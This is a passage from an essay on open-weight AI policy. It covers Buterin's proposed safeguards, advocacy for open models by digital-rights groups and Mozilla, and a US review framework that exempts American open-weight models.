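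Buterin's alternatives include wider access to open models and splitting a model's weights, presumably among several parties so none could run it alone. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* also lists cryptographic checks and international oversight. An effective accelerationist would reject the oversight, and the AI-ethics camp would object that the plan doesn't change who owns the industry. The plan also depends on defenders acting in time. If Amodei is right about engineered viruses, the world would need much better biological defences before it could safely share the most capable models.

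Access Now, an international digital-rights group, values openness for the sake of people who use AI. *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026) presents openness as a path to long-term independence and discusses projects that give people more agency over AI. The group also campaigns against government spyware and internet shutdowns, so it has reason to expect both states and the companies people depend on to abuse power.

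Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of such independence. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. None of these projects needs to beat the best closed model, and a distant company cannot easily take the tools away. But the projects would do little to restrain whoever owned the most powerful AI.

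*Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published by the Journal of Democracy in December 2026, argues for open-weight models on behalf of activists under authoritarian governments and accuses the top AI companies of trying to stop a technology that would empower the public. A dissident who uses a closed service has to trust a foreign company to keep the service available and the conversation private. Running a model locally removes that dependence, although the dissident's government can also download the model and use it to search for dissidents.

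### What Washington has done since

By mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. It also had no comprehensive policy on distillation and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on government purchases and support for American open models. The letter may have helped prevent a ban, but officials were looking at options short of a ban before it appeared.

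American open models received better treatment. In June, President Trump signed an order letting the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that officials discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would be tested, and American open-weight models would be exempt. The framework was likely to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Submission was voluntary, though executives thought refusing would be risky.

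In 2023 Andreessen predicted that regulation would protect the leading companies from open competitors. This framework did the reverse by putting an extra burden on the leaders and none on American developers who publish their weights. The exemption is also odd for safety, because the government would test a closed model, which its maker can restrict or switch off if it proves dangerous after release, but not an equally capable open one, which nobody could withdraw.

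The exemption is not very secure. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security omitted open-weight AI. American open-source developers have escaped review for now because officials chose to leave them out of an unpublished framework, not because Congress gave them a right to release their work.
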